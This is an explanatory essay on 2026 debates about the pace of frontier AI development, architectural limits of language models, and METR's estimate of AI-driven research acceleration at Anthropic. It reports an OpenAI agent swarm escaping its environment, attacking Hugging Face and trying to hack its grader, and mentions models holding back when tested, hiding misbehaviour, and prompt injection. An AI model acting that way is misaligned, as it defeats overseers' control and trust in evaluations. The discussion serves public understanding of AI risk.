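The best example of a warning that did little harm came from OpenAI in the summer of 2026. A swarm of its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei wrote that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader scoring them. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small. Axios reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development, and Amodei said that every lab should act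 as if the incident had happened to it.

The incident supports the case for gradual release less than it first appears to, because OpenAI was testing the agents, and limiting which customers could use them would not have prevented the attack. The warning may also have come late, since Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

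Learning in stages requires enough time between stages. Anthropic found that by the time long laboratory studies of biological risk produced results, more powerful models were already available. If a fault that a lab had already studied kept appearing in its later models, that would be evidence that learning in stages wasn't working, and a disaster with no smaller accident before it would be much stronger evidence.

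### Setting standards

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within a few months of its first policy, according to Anthropic's post. California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish such frameworks, and GovAI describes the labs' policies as a foundation for those rules. Anthropic counts this as a success for the "race to the top" that Amodei describes. Pachocki wants to go further and turn such policies into "widely mandated safety bars" enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. He also wrote that OpenAI sought far more computing power because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier and influence the effects of artificial general intelligence.

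This argument has the best historical evidence of the four, but it applies much better to publishing a policy than to following a demanding one. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. Axios noted that several reviewers are prominent critics with serious concerns about advanced AI, but their finding is hard to dismiss because Anthropic's own policy confirms the part about Anthropic. The finding doesn't show whether the other labs were copying Anthropic or responding to the same pressure.

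If rivals copied a careful lab's retreats on safety more readily than its safeguards, the lab's influence could do more harm than good. That influence also includes lobbying. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accuses Anthropic of refusing to back a California safety bill in 2024 until legislators had removed key provisions. A lab that sets voluntary standards while weakening compulsory ones deserves little credit for the resulting laws.

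### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a direct attack on Anthropic's version of this defence. The next day, Anthropic sold shares to the public, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while warning that it could escape human control. It says the company has used its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public, even as it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

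More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the Nobel Prize-winning economist Oliver Hart, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, noted that accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, had signed alongside AI safety researchers. The number of signatures is therefore a poor guide to how many people want a slowdown. According to the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, the signers share a worry about a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

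Much of the charge about racing is well supported. Amodei has written that recursive self-improvement is starting at Anthropic and could outrun people's ability to control AI systems. Anthropic did weaken its pledge to pause, though it is unfair to say it did so "quietly", since it published a long explanation the same day. The charge of self-serving lobbying is harder to judge because it concerns motives. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) assesses a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted. Mowshowitz found it stronger than a competing bill in some ways and weaker in others, and thought it would override so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing.

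Answering a similar accusation in September, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. In his November essay, Amodei argued more generally that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, and that this dependence matters enormously when many developers can build it.

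Both replies compare Anthropic with other developers, but the signers are asking whether it is safe enough at all. Mowshowitz thinks a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough. This seems right, so showing that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals wouldn't refute the statement.

### Calls from inside the labs

Some of the strongest evidence about the pace comes from people who work at the labs. On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development.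 Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown.

On 6 September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He said of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

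Within days, Amodei called for a slowdown. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like employees have. But the steps that would limit speed depend on agreements, first with other companies and then with other countries.

These statements clearly support the critics' view that the pace is unsafe. Pachocki and Hubinger help run the research meant to make the models safe, and both say it isn't ready for what may come. Coxon left Anthropic over the issue, so his warning is hard to dismiss as marketing.

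The statements give more mixed support to the claim that no lab can slow down alone. The July signers described strong pressure, which doesn't make slowing down impossible. Coxon agreed that Anthropic's leaders feel locked in. He said in City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* that they believe nobody else will act responsibly, but he didn't accept this as an excuse. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. OpenAI partly paused after the Hugging Face incident and still released Astra at the start of September. A lab can evidently slow some of its work for a short time and stay at the frontier, though this is little evidence of whether it could stop for a year.

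If competition is all that keeps the labs from slowing down, they should welcome rules that bind all of them. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, doubts that they do. Axios reported that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. But an audit requirement that applied to every lab wouldn't put OpenAI at a disadvantage, so the fear of being the only lab to slow down can't explain why it would oppose one.

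## The case that capability gains run into limits of the architecture

Both the labs and the critics of the race expect models to keep getting stronger. A separate criticism is about how the models are built. It has two versions, and people often call both "architectural limits".

### A ceiling on the model, or a weakness in the system

One argument is that the design of today's models limits how capable they can become. Its best-known defender is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta. In *Objective-Driven AI*, his slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) called language models that produce one token at a time "doomed" and their errors "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In April 2026 he called the industry's bet on such models reaching human-level intelligence "complete BS", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses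 a new approach to AI* (2026). He wants to build AI around a world model, which predicts how the system's actions would change the world. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to do this, so he has a commercial stake in the claim. Dubach (2026), in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, also argues for a limit, writing that "the ceiling is proved".

The other version is about a whole system, including the model, its tools and permissions, and the people who supervise it. Here the limit is the point where weaknesses that were tolerable in a chatbot start to do serious damage. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks since 1992, and Nathan Hamiel, a security researcher, argue along these lines in *LLMs + Coding Agents = Security Nightmare*. They write that "more power entails more danger", because developers give coding agents considerable authority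 and many tools while the models inside remain unreliable and easy to manipulate.

Someone who holds the second version can accept that capability is growing fast. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in one of every 1,000 actions and takes 100 actions a day, which works out to one such mistake about every ten days. Its successor is ten times as reliable, so its owner trusts it with 10,000 actions a day. It now makes about one harmful mistake a day, and its supervisor has a hundred times as many actions to check. Fast progress brings this system to its limits sooner because people hand over work faster than the weaknesses shrink. Whether people actually do that is an empirical question.

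LeCun mostly holds the first version, but he isn't alarmed. He did say at Brown that it might be dangerous for agents to act without being able to predict the consequences, and The Decoder reported his view that danger arises only if systems become autonomous. But according to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, he blamed the rogue agents of 2026 on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which labs test agents. Forlini (2026) reported his lack of concern about extinction in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Marcus is more worried, and argued in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) that voluntary measures are not enough.

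No prominent figure seems to have made the full argument that capability is growing fast and that this growth brings AI systems sooner to limits that their design makes permanent. Marcus and Hamiel come closest when they call the unreliability of language models "apparently inherent" and say that more autonomy makes it worse. But they are writing about the security of coding tools, and they advise readers not to treat coding agents as highly capable.

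### How errors compound

LeCun's slides give a short mathematical argument for a ceiling. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$, and a single failure ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent, then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

LeCun writes the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct as $(1-e)^n$, where $e$ is the chance that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. The chance of a correct answer falls to 50% at $n = \ln 0.5 / \ln(1-e)$.

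| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps | Half-way point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

However small $e$ is, the chance of success approaches zero as the answer gets longer. But the table also weakens LeCun's argument, because cutting the error rate tenfold puts the half-way point at ten times the length, and nothing in the formula prevents further cuts. If a lab halved its models' error rate every few months, the length of task they could manage would double every few months too. The formula also applies to any person who sometimes makes a mistake they can't recover from, so it can't by itself show that language models have a lower ceiling than people.

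The argument's algebra is fine, but its assumptions are doubtful. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model can't recover from them. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption. The assumption about recovery looks weakest. Astra can write up to 128,000 tokens in one go. If it couldn't recover from any error, it would have to make fewer than one per 185,000 tokens to have an even chance of a correct answer at that length. But models that reason before answering often make false starts and correct them. *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, a discussion on LessWrong, points out that the chance of a wrong answer can therefore fall as the text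 gets longer.

Miranda proposes testing LeCun's formula against a model in which a system can leave the right track and return to it. If it leaves with probability $e$ at each step and returns with probability $r$, its chance of being on track settles at

$$\frac{r}{r+e}$$

With $e$ at 1% and $r$ at 10%, this is 91%, however long the task. But to return, the system needs some sign that it has gone wrong. A programmer's tests or software that checks mathematical proofs can provide one. If nothing reveals the mistake, or if the agent has already deleted the only copy of a database, $r$ is close to zero and LeCun's formula applies again. The argument is therefore much stronger for work that is hard to check or undo than for mathematics and programming.

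### Ord's half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied a similar idea to agents. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, used data from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute that a human would need for the task, its success rate is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

where $T_{50}$ is its 50% time horizon. Like a radioactive atom, the agent has a half-life. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

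The formula implies that high reliability is possible only on much shorter tasks. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth. Time horizons were then doubling every seven months, so Ord estimated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. His curve fitted the data roughly as well as METR's, with one parameter instead of two. He took this fit as indirect evidence that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

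In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant failure rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve with a second parameter, $k$:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}$$

If $k$ is 1, this is Ord's original model. If $k$ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated $k$ at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, and the figure for agents had barely changed as models improved.

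With $k$ at 0.6, an agent does better on long tasks than Ord first thought. On a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, it succeeds 20% of the time, up from 6% in the original model. But it does worse on short tasks. If its 50% horizon is ten hours, its 99% horizon is only about 31 seconds, down from nearly nine minutes. The type of curve METR uses fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", although much useful work requires that level of reliability.

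Even the apparent fall in the failure rate may come from averaging over easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of ten minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The agent's failure rate is constant within every task. Its average success rate is 47% on one-hour tasks and 44% on two-hour tasks, whereas a single half-life that matched the one-hour result would predict a drop to 22%. The average falls so little only because the agent has already failed nearly all the hard tasks by the one-hour mark.

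Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that curves like those METR and Hamilton fitted can't rule out a failure rate that rises during each task. Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information, but only if the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps on their own. They weren't in Zhao's four experiments, and *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports failure rates that rise as agents go on. Hamilton's result is therefore only weak evidence that agents recover from their mistakes, as Ord's original fit was that they don't.

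### The cost of a longer context

Nearly all frontier models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer's central operation, attention, compares each token with every token before it. A text of $n$ tokens therefore needs about $n^2/2$ comparisons each time the network performs the operation. Increasing the context fivefold, from 200,000 tokens to 1 million, raises the number of comparisons 25-fold, from about 20 billion to 500 billion.

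Dubach cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that this quadratic growth is unavoidable unless a foundational conjecture in complexity theory is false. Memory use is also a problem, although it grows only in proportion to the length of the text. By Dubach's figures, a model with 70 billion weights needs about 320 gigabytes to keep track of a million tokens.

These results show that long contexts require much more computation, but they don't set a maximum length. Anthropic's context windows grew fivefold in about a year and a half, even though the computation for attention grows quadratically with length. Developers can also change the design. Jamba, a model from the company AI21, has one attention layer for every seven layers of a kind that needs less computation and carries a running summary of the text. This change may make a model less capable, since Dubach also cites a proof that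 every faster alternative to attention falls short on some tasks.

A longer window is also less useful if the model fails to use what is in it. Dubach cites Chowdhury's proof that a transformer has a bias against the middle of a text before any training, and concludes that the bias is built into the architecture. But training changes the network's weights, so a proof about an untrained network can't show how much of the bias remains.

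### What the proofs about false answers say

Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. Dubach treats this as a proven property of transformers, citing a 2024 theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala. The theorem applies to language models of any architecture, but only if their probabilities are calibrated, and only for facts that can't be determined from the training data.

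The theorem applies only to pre-trained models that are calibrated, which roughly means that the probabilities they give to statements match how often they are true. It also covers only facts that nothing else in the training data would reveal, such as a stranger's birthday. A calibrated model must invent such facts at a rate close to the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, about a fifth of the birthdays the model produces will be wrong. The theorem holds for any calibrated model, whether or not it is a transformer, so it gives no reason to expect a different architecture to do better.

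Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model that can't distinguish true statements from false ones will sometimes produce false ones. Under their main inequality, a pre-trained model's error rate when producing answers is at least roughly twice its error rate when telling valid answers from invalid ones in an equal mix of the two.

Kalai and colleagues then argue that the problem survives later training because of the way tests are scored. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is only 10% sure of an answer still scores better on average by guessing. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more than 75% sure. The researchers want the leading benchmarks to stop penalizing models for admitting uncertainty.

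Dubach cites this paper as showing that no computable language model can be correct on every possible query, but its main argument is that a model can avoid false answers without knowing everything, because it can decline to answer. This makes hallucination look more like a product of the race than of the architecture, since a lab that trained its model to decline questions it can't answer would lose points on the leaderboards that customers and investors watch.

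### Instructions and data in one channel

Conventional software can keep commands separate from data. For example, a programmer can make a database treat a customer's input as a name, even if it looks like a command. A language model instead receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens. Labels can mark where each part begins, but the model has only learned a tendency to obey some parts and not others, and prompt injection exploits this.

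Marcus and Hamiel doubt that developers can ever patch every variation of a planted instruction. No theorem supports this view, and training might make successful attacks rare, but attackers can keep trying. If a model resists 99.9% of planted instructions, an attacker who tries 1,000 independent variations still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Hamiel's remedies therefore work mainly outside the model. He recommends keeping language models out of safety-critical work, restricting what they can read and run, and screening their inputs and outputs. For example, an agent without email access can't email out a secret, even if it reads malicious instructions to do so. But these restrictions take away some of the tools and autonomy that the labs are competing to provide. This is the best example of the second version of the argument, since each new tool can bring in more untrusted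 text and give a manipulated model another way to do damage.

### No lasting learning after training

LeCun also wrote in his 2024 slides that language models have "no memory" and can't take account of anything that happened after their last training. Using a model ordinarily doesn't change its weights, so if a user corrects an error on Monday, the model may repeat it on Tuesday unless the correction is in the context window again. A deployed model doesn't get better at a job the way a human employee usually does over a year of doing it.

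Developers have several partial substitutes. An agent can write notes to a file and read them later, or search the web for recent facts, and frequent releases shorten the wait for a newly trained model. But notes take up space in the context window, and reading advice about a skill doesn't replace practising it.

Fixing this weakness could make safety harder. While the weights stay fixed, customers use the same model that the testers examined. If a model kept learning from its users, its behavior could drift from what the testers saw, and some users could try to teach it to behave badly.

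### Paying more for each answer

In October 2025, Ord made a second argument, about the cost of further progress. He said that reinforcement learning improves language models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer reasoning. In one comparison, a reasoning model wrote about 30 times as much before answering as its base model did, and the extra length accounted for most of the improvement.

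Ord then compared two ways of raising a score on a hard mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. This took either about 100 times as much computation per answer or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The figures are rough because he worked them out from published charts, some of which had no numbers on the horizontal axis.

Labs could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the cost of training. But a chart from xAI suggested that by July 2025 its Grok 4 had used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. At that level, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would make the whole training run cost 5.5 times as much. Ord therefore expected most further gains to come from longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every answer.

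The main reply is that prices are falling. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. If costs keep falling 13-fold a year, an answer that costs 100 times too much today will be affordable in about 22 months.

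This is a good reply to the idea that more expensive answers will make strong models unaffordable for most people. It is less decisive about the frontier, because Epoch AI measured the cost of reaching scores that models had already reached. Gaining another point at the frontier can still be expensive, as it was for Gemini 4 Neon. Ord also thought that growth in pre-training had stalled, which looks doubtful now that OpenAI has built Astra in its largest training run so far.

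### How earlier claims of fixed limits have fared

Many people have said that language models would never do things they later did. In his 2024 slides, LeCun said they were good for writing assistance, first drafts and help with code, but not for reasoning, planning, mathematics or using tools such as search engines and calculators. Less than three years later, Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and came with ten tools, including web search.

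In October 2026, LeCun acknowledged that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026). He now puts the limit in the physical world, where he says robots still struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training. He made the same point about robots in 2024. Marcus also makes a small concession in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026). He still thinks that models lack reliability, but accepts that there is an argument that things are improving. He doubts they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars invested.

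Anyone who announces a new limit should explain why it differs from those already overcome, though this record doesn't prove that every limit will be. A proof isn't always enough, because a proof about one method doesn't apply to a system that can use another. Dubach notes that GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right. A model with a code interpreter can run the calculation instead. Similarly, a search engine can supply a fact that appeared only once in the training data, and a proof checker can catch a wrong step before the model builds on it.

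These objections seriously weaken the claim that models have a ceiling. They weaken the claim about whole systems much less, because one success shows that a model can do something but not how often it will fail. Tools also create new risks. For example, a code interpreter lets a model multiply correctly, but it will also run code that a stranger has persuaded the model to write.

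## The case that capability progress is the main safety trend

Some people think models' growing abilities matter more than the errors stressed by critics who argue about architectural limits, because a system can't cause harm that is beyond its abilities. If a model knows too little biology to help make a pathogen more dangerous, nobody can use it for that, however careless the lab or malicious the user. As capability grows, more kinds of harm become possible, and last year's precautions may stop being enough. So the first thing to measure is how fast capability is growing, because this shows roughly how long labs and governments have to prepare.

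This reasoning depends on knowing what a model can't do, but tests are much better at showing what it can do. A model that completes a task clearly has the ability, but one that fails may have had too little time or the wrong tools, or may have recognised the test and held back. The problem is getting worse at METR, the nonprofit that tests frontier models, where Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

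### From a test to a safeguard

Frontier safety frameworks turn the argument into rules by setting out in advance which safeguards go with each level of dangerous capability. Deciding early helps because once a valuable model is ready, the lab has a strong financial reason to conclude that it is safe.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy worked this way for biological weapons. The threshold was a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make and use such a weapon. A model well below the threshold needed only the protections of AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). A model past it needed those of ASL-3, which were stricter about both misuse and theft of the weights. A new model went through these steps:

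1. Anthropic tested the model. If the results were far enough below the threshold, it could release the model under ASL-2.
2. Otherwise, Anthropic had to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place.
3. Meanwhile, it assessed the model again to confirm that it didn't need even stronger safeguards.
4. It could release the model once it had finished both the safeguards and the second assessment.

The first step requires the lab to show that the model is well short of the threshold. This works best when models are weak, and it stopped working for Anthropic once its models could pass most of the quick biology tests.

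### Why AI research automation matters most

AI research automation is the most important case for people who treat capability as the main safety trend. A model that speeds up AI research brings forward every dangerous capability that the research would eventually have produced, along with the benefits, whereas a model that helps people make biological weapons creates one kind of danger.

Faster research would be less worrying if safety sped up equally, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) gives a reason to doubt that it will. Safety is harder to measure than capability, especially if models try to hide their misbehaviour, and work is hard to automate when nobody can tell whether the results are good. People and institutions may not speed up much either, since they already take years to understand a new technology and respond to it.

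Chan and colleagues also describe an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap, because AI systems would produce more code and experiments than people could review, and human researchers might lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. It could also narrow the gap, because AI agents leave extensive logs and labs can monitor them continuously in a way human employees would never accept. Chan and colleagues therefore want labs to track whether safety work is speeding up as much as capability work. Anthropic had planned to let METR check how it divided its computing power between the two, but dropped the check during METR's assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

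### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set the threshold for AI research automation at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the overall rate of progress or only doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1. The difference is large because researchers can become twice as productive without their models improving twice as fast.

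The current definition is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions for "dramatically accelerated" progress:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capability to improve twice as fast as it did at the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to the research.
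- AI research automation is a plausible cause of the doubling, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic published a risk report saying it hadn't reached a doubling. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it had become less confident in its assessment because its models' scores on its most concrete tests were already too high to show further gains. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that in a private version of the report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a doubling, and the company considered a higher figure plausible.

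In early November, Anthropic told investors in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Investors may well have taken this as good news. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the original October filing to mean that the company's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

### What METR found at Anthropic

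The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training, computing power, headcount and employees' use of AI. METR took no payment but received free tokens from Anthropic. Its staff didn't try the unreleased models themselves and hadn't asked to.

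Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning those with a clear goal and a result that software can grade. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range is a judgment based on everything the team saw, including non-public evidence.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices, such as a different assumption about how difficulty varies across tasks, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

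Accounts of the report differ on which earlier period it uses as the baseline. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story, compares the current pace with that of a year earlier, and Cotra gives the baseline as the previous twelve months. Brinsa, Bot Mutiny and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) all give March 2024 to October 2025. The longer period is probably right, since three accounts give the same specific dates. The Associated Press also quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025, but that comparison illustrates a doubled pace and isn't the baseline for the main estimate.

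The baseline matters because Anthropic may have been improving unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make a return to a normal pace look like an acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR's two explanations were that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

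Scores from unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived and otherwise no change in pace. When the newer internal models are included, scores keep rising at the faster rate.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR called this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI's help they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

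AI still mostly helps people do the research. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life" that this could come soon. METR also found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding progress back. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

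Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. This is plausible, but the public evidence isn't enough to confirm it. The policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, whereas METR compared it with a 19-month period that may have included a slow stretch. If Anthropic's fastest earlier rate was 20% above its average for those months, a doubling by METR's measure is only 1.67 times the policy's baseline. A threshold of exactly two is also hard to apply because reasonable methods give results from 1.1 to 2.9.

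If the line were crossed, only Anthropic's two promises to delay would apply, and because both are conditional, the company wouldn't automatically slow down. The old rule for biological weapons tied safeguards to capability much more closely.

### Cotra's arithmetic

Cotra argues that a doubled pace of progress in AI implies a far larger speed-up in the work of Anthropic's researchers. The argument has three steps, each with its own assumption.

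The first step separates research advances from computing power. Better algorithms let a lab get more capability from the same chips, so Cotra treats capability as training compute multiplied by the effect of these advances. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. If overall progress becomes $m$ times as fast while training compute grows at its old rate, research advances have to make up the whole difference. They must come faster by a factor of

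$$a = m + (m-1)\frac{g_C}{g_A}$$

where $g_C$ and $g_A$ are the earlier contributions of compute and research advances to the growth rate. If compute supplied between a third and a half of earlier progress, doubling the overall pace means that advances must come 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

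The second step turns advances into labour. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, so doubling their working speed doesn't double their discoveries. Cotra assumes a simple formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which labour and experiment compute matter equally:

$$\text{advances per month} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

If labour and compute matter equally, and experiment compute gives no extra boost, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in advances, so advances that come 2 to 3 times as fast need 4 to 9 times the labour. The range falls to about 3 to 5 times if labour matters twice as much as compute, and rises to 8 to 27 times if compute matters twice as much as labour. If labour can't make up for missing compute at all, no amount of extra labour would produce the speed-up.

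The third step assumes that easy ideas run out. Faster research uses them up sooner, so each further advance takes more work. Anthropic's human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more labour to sustain the new pace. Cotra estimates that, after several months of this, AI may now be multiplying researchers' labour by about ten, though the true figure could be much higher or lower.

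That understates the uncertainty. The table applies the first two steps to the whole of METR's range, again assuming that compute accounted for a third to a half of earlier progress.

| Overall progress | Research advances | Labour needed, before easy ideas run out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.45 to 1.6 times as fast | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
| 2 times as fast | 2.5 to 3 times as fast | 6.3 to 9 times |
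| 3 times as fast | 4 to 5 times as fast | 16 to 25 times |

So the labour figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 25 without leaving the range that METR considers unsurprising.

The tenfold figure describes speed, and hiring ten times as many people wouldn't match it. Cotra compares it to giving every researcher ten days of working time for each day that passes outside. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, defines speed-ups in a similar way. AI provides a fourfold speed-up if Anthropic would be equally happy to trade all its AI help for technical staff who could do four hours of work in every hour. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models provided even that large a speed-up at the time.

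Cotra's estimate roughly agrees with what Anthropic's staff report. In October they said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. But this figure came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. People can also easily mistake more output for more progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported an eightfold rise in the code each engineer contributed per day, and called that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

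### Earlier automation or a self-sustaining acceleration

Cotra also warns that the speed-up could compound, since better models would speed up the research that produces still better models. A naive extrapolation then gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits this into two predictions that people often treat as one: that AI will soon automate AI research completely, and that progress will then keep accelerating, even without more computing power, until it produces superintelligence.

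Progress doesn't necessarily accelerate once AI does all the research. Suppose AI has taken over and the next major improvement takes a year. If AI speeds up research enough that each later improvement takes 80% as long as the one before, even an endless series of improvements would fit within five years, though in practice something such as a chip shortage would intervene. But if ideas get harder to find so quickly that each improvement takes 110% as long as the last, progress slows down.

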